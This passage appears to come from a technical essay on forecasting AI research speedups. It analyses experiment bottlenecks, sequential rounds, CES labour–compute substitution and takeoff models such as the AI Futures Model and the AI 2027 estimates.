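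- Each option's quality stays the same whatever else the researcher adopts.
- She knows a lower limit on the gap Δ.
- She can run any number of tests in one round.

As with repeated runs, halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed. But when two options are nearly tied, the researcher usually doesn't care which one she picks, and Agarwal and colleagues note that their algorithm extends to finding any option close enough to the best.

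Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, studied the related aim of losing as little as possible by running worse options during the experiment, as when a doctor tests treatments on real patients. For 1,000 trials, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their formula gives a loss of roughly 1,000 units with one batch, 100 with two, 52 with three and 40 with four, against 32 if the researcher could adjust after every trial. They proved that about log log T batches are necessary and sufficient to roughly match adjusting after each of T trials, and that choosing batch sizes during the experiment instead of beforehand barely helps. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) gives the same threshold for a problem in which the learner doesn't know beforehand how clearly the options differ.

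For AI research, these results mean that picking the best ideas from a finished list takes only a few rounds. If a project needs 20 rounds, most of them must have another cause. The researcher may have thought of new ideas only after seeing results, each accepted change may have altered how the next one performed, or there may have been too few GPUs. The theorems assume that every idea is on the list from the start, so they don't limit how many rounds it takes to come up with new ideas, and nobody has a comparable theorem that does.

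### Evidence from research agents

AI agents that run their own experiments allow a more direct test, because developers can change how an agent searches and keep the rest the same. In autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy published in 2026, an agent edits a small training program, trains the model on a single GPU for a fixed time and keeps the change only if the score improves. This search is greedy, meaning it always builds on the best result so far. The SkyPilot agent ran a similar search on 16 GPUs, in about 80 waves.

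Chen and colleagues compared a sequential search of this kind with a beam search. Their sequential agent keeps one program and tests one change at a time. The beam search keeps up to four programs and tests two changes to each before choosing which four to keep, so it can run eight experiments at once. Each method could run up to 100 experiments on each of nine contests. The researchers rated the methods with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players.

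| Model | Sequential search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1688 | 1439 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1702 | 1423 |

A difference of 250 points means winning about four comparisons in five. With Opus 5, sequential search did better on seven of the nine contests, probably because a line of work in the beam search could contain at most about 12 successive improvements, while the sequential agent could make up to 100.

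The budget, though, was a number of runs rather than an amount of time. At ten minutes of training per run, 100 sequential experiments take about 17 hours, while the beam search would take just over two hours on eight GPUs. In the contest on training time, the beam search reached its final result of 270 seconds after 50 experiments, or about seven waves. The sequential agent ended at 210 seconds. Sequential search makes better use of a fixed number of runs, but a laboratory with idle GPUs might prefer a somewhat worse result in an eighth of the time.

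Parallel agents sometimes perform best. With Opus 5, the best method was AutoScientists, in which a team of agents works without a central leader. With Astra, it came second to last, but it stopped after about 30 experiments on average.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agent strategies on 18 machine learning tasks, with 100 experiments each and three attempts per task. All the agents used the same language model, code editor and system for running experiments, so differences in score should come from the strategy. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means an improvement as large as the whole range of the task's measure.

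| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best-first tree search, which can return to earlier versions | 0.193 |
| Karpathy's greedy loop | 0.192 |
| Ideas fixed at the start, with no feedback between them | 0.132 |

A search that didn't use the results of earlier ideas to choose later ones scored about 30% lower than the greedy loop. This supports the view that some experiments can't be designed until the results of others are known. But a different tree search that did use feedback also scored 0.132, and scores varied widely between tasks and attempts, so feedback can't be the only factor.

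Zou and colleagues suggest that the best strategy depends on how often a small change helps. The greedy loop ranked first where improvements were common, but sixth of seven where they were rare. The seven include an agent they built, which switches from greedy search to several branches once progress stalls. That agent had the best average score, 0.208.

The number of sequential rounds depends on how often changes help. If nine changes in ten fail, a greedy agent tests about ten changes in a row against the same program, and it could have tested those ten at once. If most changes help, almost every run starts from a new program, so there are nearly as many rounds as runs. An agent that tries 100 changes and keeps 10 may therefore need only about 10 rounds, if its later ideas don't depend on the failures.

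Some researchers avoid parallel runs on purpose. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent redesigned an image-recognition model over about ten weeks and had to finish each experiment before starting the next. Safdar and Saadeldin argue that parallel runs make it harder to tell which change caused an effect and harder to diagnose failures, and they accept that running one experiment at a time takes longer. The agent submitted about 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 1.4 GPUs running continuously for the ten weeks.

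Their first reason is weaker than it looks. If four runs each make one change to the same program, the cause of each result is as clear as if the team had done the runs one at a time. The results are unclear only when several changes succeed and the team has to find out whether they work together, which one more round can settle. The second reason seems stronger, because an agent debugging four failures at once could easily mix them up.

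The one-at-a-time rule also affected what the agent tried. It kept a change only if the score improved, so Safdar and Saadeldin think it had little reason to try bold ideas that might take several steps to work. After quick early gains, it made hardly any progress for dozens of experiments. It began improving again around the time the team gave it access to research papers and allowed deeper changes to the code. This was one agent on one problem, and several things changed at once, but it suggests that a long chain of experiments can contain many rounds that contribute little.

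A common compromise is to run several chains side by side and let them exchange conclusions. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each parallel worker follows its own sequence of research cycles and starts each cycle by reading what the others have concluded. This keeps workers from repeating one another's mistakes, which is the worst problem with running them in isolation.

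### Fewer rounds or faster rounds

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent submitted about two jobs a day, although half of its substantive runs took no more than about 2.5 hours. A few long runs, including one that lasted six days, explain part of the gap, and waiting for space on a shared cluster probably explains more. A dedicated cluster would have made the rounds faster but left R unchanged, whereas launching changes in groups of four would have reduced R without speeding up any round.

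Even with instant analysis, the example team would need 20 days to do its 20 one-day runs in sequence. To be ten times as fast, it would have to finish in eight days instead of 80. That would require runs of at most 0.4 days if the team kept all 20 rounds, or at most eight rounds if each run still took a day. Larger batches alone could not shorten runs to 0.4 days, because in the earlier example they could not shorten them below half a day. The team would also have to use smaller models, faster code or algorithms that train in fewer steps, or else do fewer rounds.

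Even if each project in a research field is short, one may depend on another's discovery, so a laboratory cannot start the second until it has finished the first. Counting R for a single project therefore understates the sequential part of long-run progress, while treating every project in a field as one chain overstates it.

### Davidson's remark about sequential experiments

Davidson replied to the compute objection but also pointed out a version of it that most of the replies don't address. If experiments have to run one after another and can't be shortened beyond some point, the limit is how many fit into a day, and extra chips don't raise it. One of the replies is that the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of roughly 100 million in 13 years, far more than research labour did, without either becoming useless. That reply doesn't address the sequential limit because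 it is only about the quantity of compute.

He sketched the idea with a formula:

progress per week = log(1000 + √L × √E)

L is research labour and E is the number of experiments. While √L × √E is small compared with 1,000, progress rises in proportion to it. Beyond that, each further gain takes a much larger increase in effort.

The formula gives some progress even with no research, so it is fairer to count only the progress above log 1000. Suppose the number of experiments is fixed and we want progress to be ten times as fast. If √L × √E is 1,000 today, it must grow about 1,000-fold, which requires about a million-fold increase in labour. If it is only 100 today, a 250-fold increase in labour is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how large √L × √E is today relative to a constant that nobody has measured.

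That is one of Davidson's reasons for doubting the argument. Using it requires picking a constant that makes today's researchers far more productive than much slower ones would be, yet means vastly better researchers would add little. He also thinks the formula underestimates how much researchers could improve the quality of experiments and shorten them. Applied to other sciences, the formula would mean that expanding research becomes pointless past a certain size, which he says has never happened.

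The comparison with other sciences is the weakest of these reasons, because those fields grew over decades and mostly by adding projects that could run side by side. A software intelligence explosion would have to fit many discoveries that build on one another into months. Davidson's point about shorter and better experiments is stronger, and it can be tested because it implies that R and t can both fall a long way. The agents that cut 761 training steps to 267 are a small piece of evidence for it. He still expects a sequential limit to apply to some extent.

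### Drawing the chain and counting R

An estimate of R should start from a list of every run in a real project, with an arrow from one run to another only if the second needed something from the first. If the researcher would have launched the later run in the same form whatever the earlier result had been, there is no arrow, even if the runs took place weeks apart. R is the number of runs on the longest path along the arrows.

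Suppose a team tests a new kind of attention and launches eight runs one after another.

| Run | Days | Launched after | Did it need that run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unmodified small model | 1 | | |
| B: repeat of A with other random numbers | 1 | A | No |
| C: first new variant, small model | 1 | B | No |
| D: second new variant, small model | 1 | C | No |
| E: third variant, designed to fix a fault in D | 1 | D | Yes, for its design |
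| F: best variant, medium-sized model | 3 | E | Yes, to choose the variant |
| G: further training of the model from F | 2 | F | Yes, for the trained model |
| H: unmodified medium-sized model | 3 | G | No |

The launch order suggests eight rounds, and with a day of analysis after each run, the project took 21 days. But the longest path is D, E, F, G, so R is 4. If the team had launched A, B, C, D and H together, it would have finished the same eight runs and their analysis in 11 days.

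To go below four rounds, the team has to look at the reason for each arrow. It could launch medium-sized runs of all three variants at the same time as E, without waiting to find out which is best. The project would then take three rounds and nine days, but it would include two more three-day runs that the team will probably discard. The arrow from F to G has to stay, because G continues training the model that F produces. The team could also remove the arrow from D to E by predicting the fault in the second variant, but then the estimate should include the chance that the prediction is wrong.

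The count can be misleading when runs differ greatly in length. A path of four runs that takes seven days limits the project more than a path of six runs that takes three days, so it helps to find the longest path in days as well.

Logs usually record when runs started but rarely why, so a forecaster often has to give a range for R. The upper end is the number of waves. In the second campaign on Meta's search-suggestion model, agents tested 1,097 changes about seven at a time, or roughly 157 waves. The lower end is the length of the chain left after tracing back from the final result and keeping only the changes that mattered to it. In that campaign, the ten changes with the largest gains would make a chain of about ten. A better researcher who didn't know those changes in advance would need a number of rounds somewhere in between, and a forecaster who uses a single figure for R should explain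 where in the range it lies.

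## Putting the three savings into a takeoff model

Estimates of the number and size of experiments, and of how many must run in sequence, apply to single projects. To forecast AI progress, a modeller has to convert them into a change in the overall pace of research, usually with a formula that combines labour and compute. A tenfold saving can make research ten times as fast, less than three times as fast or no faster at all, depending on where it enters the formula.

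### The CES function and its ceiling

The usual formula is the CES function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. Near today's values, 1% more compute speeds up progress by about α%.
- ρ sets how easily labour and compute replace each other.

Today's values of Y, K and L all count as 1, so Y = 10 means progress ten times as fast as today.

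Economists often convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1 and the function becomes K^α × L^(1−α), known as Cobb–Douglas, in which enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, so Y can never exceed α^(1/ρ) × K. With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and today's compute, that ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Forethought gives the ceilings for several values of ρ, all with α = 0.5.

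| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible pace with today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI's sceptics used −0.4, from a 2014 estimate for US manufacturing, and argued that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

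The ceiling depends just as heavily on α. Davidson chose 0.5 because AI companies want both more top researchers and more chips, though he doubts that it is exactly right. Cunningham and colleagues suggest checking α against company budgets. If a company spends its money where it gains most, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which for compute at today's values is α. MiniMax and Z.ai spent 72% to 75% of their combined compute and staff budgets on compute. At α = 0.75 and ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is about 4 instead of 32, and ρ would have to be about −0.08 to bring it back to 32. These shares may be too high for American laboratories, which pay larger salaries, and they include compute for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, which would give a ceiling of about 8.

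Research approaches the ceiling slowly. At ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, the pace is about 10 with a thousand times today's labour and about 24 with a million times. Davidson concludes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the difference, because at ρ = 0 the pace is 32 with a thousand times the labour, three times as fast as at −0.2, and the gap grows to 16-fold with 100,000 times the labour.

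### Objections to the ceiling

Davidson first argues against the low ceilings on the grounds that the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in typical studies, whereas labour in a software intelligence explosion would grow by many orders of magnitude on the same chips. Studies of longer periods also tend to find values of ρ closer to 0. The economist Chad Jones suggests this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks, in which case the long-run value would apply.

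The studies also measure only the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. That seems a serious gap for research, where ability matters so much. Forethought also argues that AI research has many routes to progress, some of which need few large experiments, and that researchers would move to whichever route made the best use of plentiful labour. If so, ρ would rise as labour grew, and a value estimated from today's mix of research would set the ceiling too low.

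Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the historical objection that compute for experiments grew 100 million-fold without compute or labour becoming useless. He estimates that research labour grew 1,000 to 10,000-fold over the same 13 years, or perhaps 100-fold after allowing for better researchers and for how badly large groups work in parallel. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, growth that uneven should have left one of them nearly worthless.

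The CES function shows how strong this objection is. Suppose both inputs matter equally today and ρ is −0.4. At the time of the first large neural networks, with a hundred-millionth of today's compute and a hundredth of today's labour, doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 0.2%, which is hard to believe. At ρ = −0.2, it would have sped up progress by about 4%, which is still low but easier to believe. The objection therefore counts heavily against −0.4 and only moderately against −0.2.

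Davidson found the argument persuasive enough to move towards values above −0.2. He thinks it is weaker if K counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because the number of those experiments has changed far less over the past decade. Another reply is that chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over the same period, so companies would have bought far more chips even if they were fairly poor substitutes for researchers. Greenblatt answers that, if they were poor substitutes, companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, and he sees no sign of that.

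Greenblatt also imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He guesses that it would make progress about ten times more slowly. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped mattering at exactly OpenAI's current level. The CES function does imply this kind of asymmetry at ρ = −0.2, where dividing labour by 1,000 slows progress about 96-fold but multiplying it by 1,000 speeds progress up only about 10-fold.

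Davidson calls the slow company thought experiment probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments, but he doesn't think it is decisive. The slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, while researchers at real companies complain that they have too few. Their complaints are independent evidence that compute already limits progress.

His remaining argument is that the low ceilings are implausible. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he thinks a limit below 30 is also unlikely. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The researchers Forethought interviewed about abundant AI labour guessed that it might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, which is compatible with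 a ceiling of 32 and with much lower ones.

### Where each saving goes

A modeller can keep the three savings apart by adding two quantities to the CES function and putting a limit on the result:

pace = the smaller of g × [α(K/c)^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ) and the cap

Here c is the size of the average experiment and g is the progress per experiment, both relative to today. The cap is the fastest pace that the sequential rounds allow.

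If experiments become a tenth the size, c is 0.1, which has the same effect as ten times the compute. If researchers get ten times as much progress from each experiment, g is 10 and the function's output rises tenfold. The table compares the two at ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, before the cap.

| Labour (L) | No saving | Experiments ten times smaller | Ten times the progress per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
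| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 10 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 60 | 104 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 199 | 236 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 320 | 320 |

With today's labour, the smaller experiments speed up research 2.8-fold. With a thousand times the labour they speed it up 5.7-fold, and with unlimited labour tenfold. As labour grows, compute gradually becomes the only scarce input, so saving it comes to speed up research as much as improving the whole research process does.

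In the example project, running a tenth as many experiments had the same effect as running each on a tenth of the GPUs. The two differ in the CES function because every experiment there requires labour, while the project formula counts overhead only once per round. Smaller experiments save only compute, since someone still has to design, code and analyse each one. Skipping useless experiments saves labour as well, so running a tenth as many is like having ten times the labour and ten times the compute, which gives exactly ten times the output.

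Some avoided runs save little labour, though. Launching a sixteenth copy of a run with a different random seed takes a researcher seconds, so a team that needs fewer repeats mostly saves compute. A modeller should treat that saving as a smaller c, even though N fell. The same goes for pairing runs to cancel random variation. But the saving from choosing ideas better belongs in g, because each rejected idea would have taken someone's time.

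Fewer rounds raise the cap but don't change g or c. The example project takes 80 days today and could not take less than 20 without fewer rounds or shorter runs, so its cap is 4 times today's pace. The next table applies this cap to a laboratory with 1,000 times today's labour, assuming for simplicity that the rest of its research has the same cap.

| Tenfold saving | Pace without the cap | Cap | Resulting pace |
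|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Size, with fewer GPUs per run | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Size, with shorter runs | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Progress per experiment, same rounds | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| Rounds | 10.4 | 40 | 10.4 |
| Rounds and size (fewer GPUs) | 60 | 40 | 40 |

With these numbers, a laboratory that got ten times the progress from each experiment but still needed 20 rounds would gain nothing. That case is extreme, since choosing experiments better often saves rounds too. If better judgement lets each round advance the project ten times as far, the project needs a tenth as many rounds, and the modeller should raise both g and the cap. If better judgement only removes runs that would have happened in parallel with useful ones, the cap stays the same.

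The switch between the two limits is also more gradual in reality. Projects need different numbers of rounds, so some reach their caps long before others, and a laboratory can move its chips to the projects that can still speed up. A laboratory-wide cap is therefore hard to estimate from one project, and the cap of 4 is only an illustration.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released the AI Futures Model in late 2025 to replace the models behind *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI progress published in April that year. It predicts when AI will be able to do all the coding at an AI company and how long superintelligence will take after that. Its equation for experiment throughput, X, is a CES function of experiment compute and coding labour, but with an exponent on each input:

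X = [α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

C is experiment compute, L is coding labour, and the numbers are the developers' central or default values. The exponents represent diminishing returns to doing more in parallel, so a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times the labour, and ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much.

The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, T:

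research effort = T × X

A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. The company's overall taste is the average over its researchers, and AI systems replace whichever humans they surpass. T therefore corresponds to g in the formula above, and choosing better experiments has its full multiplying effect.

The equations have no variable for the size of an experiment. To add a size saving, a modeller can raise C, but the exponent makes the effect smaller than in the plain CES function. With α = 0.5, an illustrative choice, experiments ten times smaller raise throughput about 2.0-fold at today's labour, 2.5-fold with a thousand times the labour and at most 4.5-fold at any level of labour. Putting the same tenfold saving into T would raise research effort tenfold at every level of labour.

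Better algorithms do not increase experiment compute in the takeoff model either. The takeoff model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to measure how capable the AI models are, but C counts only the company's actual chips. In effect, it assumes that experiments grow as fast as efficiency does, which is the strong form of the near-frontier assumption. Barnett's figures suggested that experiments grow more slowly than training runs, which points to a weaker form.

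The AI Futures Model also has no separate cap for sequential rounds. Because the exponent is 0.5, doubling the number of coders always multiplies the labour term by about 1.4, so each extra coder adds less but still helps. The only hard limit on labour comes from scarce compute. The developers' 90% range for the pace of progress with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the current pace, which is so wide that it could be consistent with almost any assumption about rounds.

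A missing size variable matters most after AI takes over the research, because it can decide whether progress accelerates. The model's software efficiency, S, grows at this rate:

growth rate of S = T × X / S^β

β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. On fixed chips with abundant coding labour, X hardly changes. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of S, the growth rate rises when m is greater than β. The developers call this a taste-only singularity, and Lifland's parameters give it a 38% chance.

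Suppose that experiments also shrink as software improves, so that each doubling of S cuts their size by a factor of 2^s. The same chips are then equivalent to S^s times as much compute. With abundant labour, throughput grows as S^(0.65s), and progress accelerates if m + 0.65s is greater than β. A one-off tenfold saving speeds up every later doubling by the same factor but doesn't affect this condition, whereas a saving that keeps growing with S could turn a slowing takeoff into an accelerating one. So the modeller needs to know both how large a claimed size saving is and whether it is a single gain or a trend.

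One critic who went through the model with its developers raised a related objection. The estimates behind the throughput equation came from questions about human researchers, such as what they would do with ten times the compute. Superhuman researchers might learn to run each experiment with less compute and might coordinate better, which would weaken the penalties for working in parallel. He was unsure whether this differed from giving them better taste. The calculation above suggests that it does, since at today's labour a tenfold saving in size is worth 2.0 and a tenfold gain in taste is worth 10. One of the developers agreed that the penalties for AI and human labour would ideally differ.

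Lifland roughly adjusted for this omission in his own forecast. The model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows within three years of AI taking over all coding. He raised this to 60%, partly because he expected companies with abundant labour to move towards research that needs less compute. His main reason was that AI would also speed up hardware research and production.

A modeller who fills the gap has to avoid counting a saving twice. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's small survey, the speedup was 6.25 for all research skills together and 3.25 for selecting experiments alone. The larger number presumably includes the gains from smaller and better-designed runs, so adding a separate size saving is reasonable with 3.25 in T, but with 6.25 it would mostly repeat a saving already counted.

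METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Most of its simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. From this, the note tentatively concludes that current trends in compute and automation would produce extremely powerful AI even without the superhuman research taste that drives the original model. The simulations assume that compute keeps growing, so they don't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

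### The AI 2027 team's draft simulation

*Pseudocode for the model*, also by the *AI 2027* team, describes a draft simulation that follows individual experiments. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own times for design, software design, programming, running and analysis, and its own expected improvement in algorithms. Ten research teams represent the whole company.

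A team picks an experiment, does the design and coding, and launches the run. During the run, the team can prepare another experiment, up to three at a time. When a run ends, the team analyses it and the company's algorithms improve by that experiment's amount. Better algorithms make the AI systems more capable, which speeds up design, coding and analysis according to a schedule the developers chose by hand, but does not speed up the runs. A separate factor for monitoring, which falls over time, shortens the runs, for example because the team stops bad runs earlier.

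These rules cap how much a team can gain from doing its own work faster. Suppose each experiment takes a team three weeks of design, coding and analysis, followed by a one-week run. Since the team can work on the next experiment during the run, it finishes one every three weeks. If AI makes all the team's own work instant, it can keep three runs going at once and finish three a week, nine times as many. If runs took four weeks, the team would still finish one experiment every three weeks before the speedup, but only three every four weeks after it, a speedup of 2.25 times.

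A modeller using this simulation could raise the cap by shortening the runs or by letting each team run more than three experiments. The draft says the limit of three should probably rise over time. But cutting the GPUs each run needs would change nothing, because the pseudocode doesn't include the compute each experiment uses. The AI Futures Model has the opposite gap, since it includes compute but not run length.

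The draft doesn't contain true sequential rounds either. Each experiment in the pool has sequential stages, but none has to wait for another's result, so in principle a company with enough teams could run all 10,000 at once. Modelling R directly would require arrows between experiments, like those in the attention project, so that some become available only after others finish.

Taste also works differently in this simulation. A team with a taste of T looks at T random experiments and runs the one with the best expected improvement for the team's working time. This amounts to choosing the best of T ideas with perfect predictions. If the scores were normally distributed, raising T from 10 to 100 would increase the advantage over a random pick only about 1.6 times. The simulation draws its values from lognormal distributions, which have heavier tails, so taste helps more than that, but progress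 still doesn't grow in proportion to it. The taste value of 3.7 in the AI Futures Model is a multiplier, so it would be a mistake to copy it into this simulation as a number of draws.

### Trammell's parallelisation limit

Trammell argues that standard growth models have no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so he adds one. In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, carry it out and combine the results. His example of this technology is agent teams, Anthropic's system for coordinating many AI agents on one project.

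Trammell's limit works like the cap in the formula above, except that research itself can raise it. Whether automating AI research leads to an explosion then depends on how fast the limit rises, and he distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit never matters and the standard result holds.
- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
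- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

We can illustrate the cases with Forethought's imaginary AI researcher, using the version where each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. For the second and third rows, we assume that the limit on parallel work binds from the start.

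| Usable researchers after each doubling | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many (all of them) | 0.75 | Efficiency runs away after 8 months |
| 1.7 times as many | 0.88 | Efficiency runs away after 17 months |
| 1.5 times as many | 1 | One doubling every two months, indefinitely |

All three rows have the same chips and the same supply of ideas, so their outcomes differ only because of the number of researchers who can work side by side. A fairly small change in that number, from 1.7 to 1.5, replaces an explosion with steady growth. Nobody has measured this quantity well, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied it.

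He gives two reasons why AI research isn't perfectly parallel. Experiments have serial depth, and researchers have to coordinate to avoid repeating one another's work. Only serial depth has to do with sequential rounds and run length. In Trammell's model, cutting R or t would raise the limit, and so would improving how agents share results, which the formula for project length leaves out. He expects a large one-time jump in coordination when AI replaces human researchers, since copies of one system can share code and experiment logs without years of training. The jump would delay the point at which the limit binds but wouldn't remove the limit.

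Trammell's limit applies to growth in the number of researchers, and he treats better research taste as a separate way to speed up research, which leaves open whether taste could get round the limit. It could if it made each round of experiments more productive, but not if it only saved runs that would have gone in parallel. An experiment he proposes would help answer this. It would give ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Repeating it with more capable agents in groups of the same size would show how far taste can raise the pace when adding agents no longer helps.

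### When one merged variable is harmless

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity for research effort. This assumes that all three interact in the same way with the algorithms researchers have already found. The assumption lets them estimate the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. In their calibration, labour and experimental compute each roughly triple every year.

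Merging the inputs is safe while they grow at the same rate. If K and L both triple, output from the CES function triples whatever the value of ρ, so an error in ρ can't distort the forecast. The assumption is weaker when one input grows much faster than the other, as compute for OpenAI's internal coding agents may have done when its share grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this implies much faster current growth in research effort, but leave it out because they don't know how much of the spending goes to these agents.

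The choice of ρ also matters fairly little when one input changes moderately. With ten times the labour and the same compute, the pace is 3.2 at ρ = 0 and 2.8 at ρ = −0.2, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in most forecasts. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace at ρ = 0 is three times the pace at ρ = −0.2.

Treating size savings and gains in progress per experiment as the same thing is most misleading early in a takeoff, when a tenfold size saving speeds up research 2.8-fold and a tenfold gain in progress per experiment speeds it up tenfold. It becomes harmless once labour is so plentiful that compute is nearly the only limit. With a million times today's labour, the two speedups are 8.4-fold and tenfold, so a modeller who confuses them makes an error of less than 20%. That holds only while the cap for sequential rounds is far away, and plentiful labour pushes research towards that cap.

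Before merging anything, a modeller can make three checks:

- Compare compute time with the depth of typical projects. If N·c/P is many times larger than R × (h + t), compute binds and rounds can stay out of the model for now. In the example project it is only 1.5 times as large, so the cap matters almost immediately.
- Enter the same saving as a smaller c, as a larger g and as a higher cap, and run the forecast each way. If the dates barely move, the choice doesn't matter. If they move by years, the forecast needs evidence about where the saving belongs.
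- Ask how a change in the ratio of labour to compute would affect the forecast. If a plausible change in ρ moves it more than the savings themselves do, better estimates of the savings won't help much.

Companies could easily supply evidence on ρ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would reveal α and whether doubling both inputs doubles progress. If a manager expected only 1.4 times the progress from doubling both, that would point to a limit the CES function leaves out, such as rounds of experiments that cannot overlap. But doubling is too small a change to reveal ρ, as this table of the pace with extra compute and today's labour shows (α = 0.5).

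| Compute multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

No manager can tell 1.41 from 1.38, so the survey would have to ask about a hundredfold change. Managers have never experienced a change that large within a single project, so their answers would be much more speculative. Cunningham and colleagues also make a more expensive suggestion, which is to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. This avoids the problem if AI agents supply the labour, because a laboratory can give one team a hundred times as many agents as another.

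## Checking published estimates of the experiment bottleneck

Forecasters often publish a single number for how much faster AI research would go with abundant AI labour. Before putting such a number into a takeoff model, a reader can ask three questions:

1. Which savings does the number include, and what do they speed up? "Better experiments" can mean fewer experiments, smaller ones or fewer sequential rounds. The speedup can apply to the experiments in a project, to software progress or to all AI progress.
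2. Which limit does the forecaster assume? It could be the supply of GPUs, the length of the runs or the time staff need between runs.
3. Did the forecaster multiply factors that share a limit? Two savings that both reduce compute time (N·c/P) multiply only until sequential runs (R·t) take longer than the compute time.

### The superhuman coder in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for each of its human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding as a whole would become about 100 times as fast and that humans would still choose the experiments. Their estimate of the effect on research has five factors.

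| Factor | Guess | What it changes in the project formula |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | More GPUs for one project (P), which shorter overhead (h) makes useful |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | Size (c), and perhaps run length (t) |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | Number (N) through bug checks, size (c) through early stopping and busier GPUs |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | Number (N), because each run tests more |
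| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | Number (N), which rises if copies of one system share blind spots |

The middles of these ranges multiply to about 5.8, and the 90% range for the product is 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5. They thought the list might be too pessimistic, because the coders would also help a little with choosing experiments. But the same method gave an implausibly high number for the next milestone, which suggested the method was too optimistic.

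None of the five factors reduces the number of rounds. The four speedups mostly cut compute time, and their combined factor is about 6.5. In the example project, that would cut compute time from 60 days to 9. But 20 rounds of one-day runs would still take 20 days, so the project could become at most four times as fast, even with no overhead.

A larger speedup requires shorter runs. If smaller experiments shortened every run by about a third, the project would take 13 days without overhead. If human scientists still needed a quarter of a day per round to study the results, it would take 18 days, about 4.5 times as fast as today. So a speedup of 5 is possible for a project like this one, but only under favourable assumptions. It is easier to reach in projects with many short runs, where compute time is a much larger share of the total.

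### The superhuman AI researcher in AI 2027

A superhuman AI researcher does all research tasks as well as the best human, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies. To estimate its effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the coder's speedup of 5 by seven more factors.

| Factor | Guess | Main quantity | Shares a limit with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | GPUs per project (P) | The same factor in the coder's 5 |
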